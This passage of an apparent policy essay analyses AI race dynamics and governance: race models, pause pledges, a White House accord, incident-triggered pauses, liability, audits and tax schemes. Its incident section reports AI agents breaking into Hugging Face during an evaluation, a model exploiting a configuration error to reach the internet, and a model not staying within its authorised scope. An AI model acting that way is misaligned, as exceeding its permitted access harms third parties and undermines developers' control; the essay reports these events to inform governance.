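| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
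| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information usually makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. The fourth row is a partial exception. Teams that know only their own capability take risks whenever it is low, even if their rival's is lower.

A contract could reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in every case. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a commitment by companies to share very large profits from AI. If the winner of a two-team race with full enmity must give the loser a third of its gains, a rival's success is worth half as much to each team as its own, so e falls from 1 to 0.5. With public capabilities and a µ of 2, the risk then falls from 42 to 23 per cent. The contract would work only if all the leading companies signed it and a court could make the winner pay. It would be less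 effective if the companies' leaders wanted power or prestige more than money.

The result about information depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also allows for luck, and finds that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from rivals who discover they are close.

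Companies can also watch one another and change speed, which neither model includes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and by 5 per cent if they keep pace with safety knowledge. Keeping pace is then more profitable for them only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

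The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, much as countries could all join the ozone treaty or all stay out. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Information about whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace can therefore make restraint possible, but information about who is ahead can make a race worse. An evaluator inside a company could confirm that the company is keeping to the slower pace without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

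Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff, but raised their own risk of a setback. Among 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk-taking, though less consistently. Both findings are exploratory, and the preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it, were not supported.

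### Does safer technology lead to more risk-taking?

A government can pay for safety research without anyone else's agreement, but developers may respond by taking more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that this response can weaken or reverse the benefit. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a military AI system with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, or a more powerful version with a 20 per cent risk, and it chooses the cautious one. If research lowers the risk of the powerful version to 8 per cent, the state may switch, which would raise the risk of disaster from 2 to 8 per cent. If the state switches, everyone is safer than before only if research has brought the powerful version's risk below 2 per cent. If the state was already using the powerful version, any reduction in its risk makes everyone safer.

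Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a milder effect in a model of three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human experts. For illustration, Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. But the companies speed up, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the risk at 66 per cent.

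In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress instead favours restraint, because firms that stay within the safe limit can then advance faster. The results differ because firms in Gan's model always accept some risk in return for speed, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's can avoid it entirely by waiting. Gan's assumption is more realistic if no such safe limit exists for AI, or if nobody can tell where it is.

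### Promises to slow down

The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 bound only one company. Gan's model gives a rough idea of what such a pledge could achieve. In the model, if one of three companies cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50 per cent to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas the same limit on all three companies would cut it to 6 per cent. This supports Anthropic's argument that one company can achieve far less than a common rule, but not the claim that restraint by one company is pointless, because an 18-point fall would still matter a great deal.

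*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. One company's precaution thus led another to promise the same, which is the loop Anthropic had hoped for in 2023.

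An evaluator can measure a company's pace but has no power to limit it. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data shows that outsiders can learn a lot this way, though they can't always publish what they learn.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, appoint a team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

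| Commitment | Who made it | Would it slow development? | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to pause | Anthropic | Yes, if safeguards fell behind | None beyond lost trust |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not directly | None beyond lost trust |
| White House accord | Six companies | Not directly | None |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Not directly | None |

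The accord could still reduce risk if audits lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, although the companies also race faster. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Doing so would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

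Gan also considers the opposite of a speed limit, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, and companies would slow down as much as under a common rule. In practice, companies would withhold some findings, and the rest would reach foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse them.

Competition law could hinder an agreed slowdown, and perhaps even the accord's regular meetings to set standards. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. A slower pace would benefit a company that already leads, which is a reason for someone other than the leaders to set the pace.

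Talks between governments have only begun. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the United States and China would hold their first meeting by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't change what either gains by being ahead.

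*The IAEA Solution*, a model of two rivals developing dangerous technologies, describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose by breaking it. For AI, the leader would need to share something valuable that did not help its rival build the technology the rival had given up. Medical discoveries might qualify, but better methods of training models would not.

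### From an incident to a pause

Incidents can create a balancing loop if more capable models cause more incidents and each incident makes a company slow down. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how quickly this loop can work and how long its effect lasts. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The July and August dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack, its *Path to Astra*, and reports by Fortune and Axios.

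| Step | Hugging Face attack | Internet access in September |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | 2 or 20 September (reports differ) |
| Discovery | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | By 20 September |
| Restraint | On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September |
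| End | OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August | OpenAI resumed training on 1 October |

The first response took up to five weeks. It is unclear how long the second took. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, 18 days before the pause, but Press Trust of India had earlier dated it to 20 September, the day the pause began. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is less than a quarter of the seven weeks for which the median leading model stays ahead.

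The pause led OpenAI to make repairs, after which it resumed training. The company had AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. NDTV adds that OpenAI barred internet access when training its most advanced models. The company also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so there were many more incidents than those that led to pauses. The loop corrected security failures, but it was not designed to slow development to any particular speed.

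OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra could have a longer effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. More secure computers would not solve that problem. But a company can keep using and improving a model it doesn't release, so shelving a release may hurt its revenue more than its research.

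Rivals did not match OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic had halted some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, but that was because its own models had breached three organisations during evaluations. It released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 the day before the pause ended. Both companies must have prepared these launches well in advance, so the dates show only that neither changed its plans. News that OpenAI had resumed training appeared about three weeks after it did so, which would have made it hard for a rival to pause for the same period.

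If only the company that reports an incident slows down, it falls behind its competitors and has less reason to look for further incidents. A rule could instead require all developers to suspend the same kind of training until they had fixed the same flaw. Governments would have to adopt the rule. Its main side effect would be to make hiding incidents more tempting, so it would need inspectors with access to internal records and protection for whistleblowers.

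Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that regulators have to act early, because by the time they understand a harm it may be too late to prevent it. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how far the disease will spread. They also observe that major AI rules include procedures for amendment but do not specify what information should prompt one. An agreed trigger, such as an AI agent reaching the internet without permission, would shorten the delay in responding, but it would also stop work over some harmless incidents.

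### Making safety pay

Liability changes what a company gains by cutting precautions. Suppose a company earns €20 million by releasing a model a month early without testing it, and this adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs other people €5 billion. The expected harm is €50 million, so a company that has to pay for all of it is better off testing. But if the company has only €1 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is €10 million and releasing early is still profitable.

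Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer covering the full €5 billion would have to charge about €50 million more for the untested model, which would again make testing worthwhile. However, insurers base prices on past losses, and serious AI accidents have been too rare to provide much data. No insurer could pay for a disaster that ruined a whole country, and courts could not compensate anyone if nobody survived.

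The experiment with 338 participants is another reason for caution, because unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum risk of a personal setback was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Companies with lawyers and accountants may react more to a higher penalty than participants in a brief game did, but people who fear falling behind may not weigh penalties as carefully as the theory assumes.

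An audit helps only if the auditor has reason to report problems. Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors check some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI company that picks its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, although the safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution.

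Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that private regulators should compete to develop better methods of oversight. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms but could choose which. A regulator that found a cheaper way to prevent accidents would win customers, so competition would speed up work on safety methods as well as on AI itself.

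Private regulation could also reward leniency. Suppose a private regulator can earn an extra €2 million by approving unsafe models, but would lose a licence worth €10 million if the government found out. Leniency is profitable unless the government detects more than 20 per cent of such cases. The government therefore still needs enough experts to check the regulators' work, though fewer than it would need to inspect every model itself.

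California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million. That is little to a company with billions in revenue if breaking the rules lets it launch earlier, so publicity may matter more than the fine. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

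An Illinois law that took effect the same month applies to employers rather than developers. It prohibits them from using AI in decisions such as hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Because the law is based on effects, a company can't avoid it by dividing one system into several parts that each look harmless, as in Paz's invented example. Employers who fear complaints have a reason to demand evidence from AI vendors that their products don't discriminate, which could make careful testing a selling point. But employers may also stop using AI that is fairer than the managers it replaced, if bias is easier to prove in court when it comes from a program than from a person.

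Each state could pass its law without waiting for others, and companies that want to do business there have to comply. But a state can enforce rules only against companies within its jurisdiction, and developers elsewhere can still publish open-weight models.

### Keeping institutions dependent on people

As AI replaces workers, taxes on AI companies could make up for lost wages. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax, in shares, of 2.5 per cent of their market value, and that citizens receive a yearly payment partly in shares. If nobody sold any of these shares, citizens would own about 22 per cent of the companies after ten years.

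Shares are harder to take away from people than a payment from the government's budget. Alaska pays its residents a popular yearly dividend from a fund built on the state's oil revenue, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Shares that carry votes also restore some dependence on the public, because directors then need ordinary citizens' support to keep their jobs. Much of this benefit would disappear if people sold their shares to wealthy investors, or if founders kept a special class of shares with most of the votes.

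A single government could introduce such a tax. Some companies might move abroad, but a country with many customers could tax the companies' sales to them instead. If the tax applied only to AI companies, they would become a large source of public money, which would give the government a reason to protect their profits.

In a 2024 essay, Critch explained why he had turned to building AI for health care. He worried that automated industries such as mining, manufacturing and computing could come to serve one another instead of people. If industries that exist to meet human needs, such as health care, food and education, adopt AI quickly, he argued, more of the economy will continue to depend on human customers. This strategy changes which companies grow, and entrepreneurs can start on it without a law or a treaty.

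The strategy works only if these industries can keep up with the rest of the economy. Health care accounts for about 18 per cent of the American economy. If the rest of the economy grew by 20 per cent a year and health care by 10 per cent, health care's share would fall to about 4 per cent after 20 years. If AI raised health care's growth to 15 per cent, its share would still fall to about 9 per cent, so the strategy would slow the decline but not stop it.

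The industry also needs patients who can pay. Most of the money for health care comes from wages, taxes and insurance premiums, so if people lost their incomes, better medicine would not create demand. Critch's strategy therefore depends on something like the tax or the shares. Health care companies will also probably replace many of their staff with AI, and would then still depend on people as patients but less as workers. As with pensioners, being a customer protects people only while they have money or votes. There is no evidence yet that growth in one industry changes how the rest of the economy treats people. Critch also works in the industry he recommends.

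Governments could also reserve some tasks for people, for example by requiring human officers to authorise arrests or the use of weapons. That would preserve the officers' power to refuse an order, but this power is of little use if they approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day without reading them. A country at war might also be the first to abandon the rule.

### The case for rules aimed at a few companies

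Critics of indirect measures can point out that only a few companies build the most capable systems. A government can write to six chief executives in a day, whereas insurance markets, share schemes and new industries take years to develop. OpenAI's September pause shows that a single company can stop training within weeks of an incident. A regulator with the power to order such a pause would not have to wait for the company to volunteer, and could order the company's rivals to stop too.

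Chip makers are an even smaller group, since TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. A government could require Nvidia, Google and other suppliers to report who buys large numbers of chips, or forbid sales to companies that refuse inspections. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a company's safety culture has improved. American export controls show that governments can restrict chip sales, but smugglers get around the controls, which also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

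Rules based on computing power also weaken as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, regulators would have to lower the limit by two thirds every year to keep capability at today's level, and within a few years the limit would apply to many more companies than the original six. A list of named companies also goes out of date as new companies catch up. In Gan's model, a fourth company joining the race raises the risk from 75 to 81 per cent, so regulators would have to add each newcomer before it caught up.
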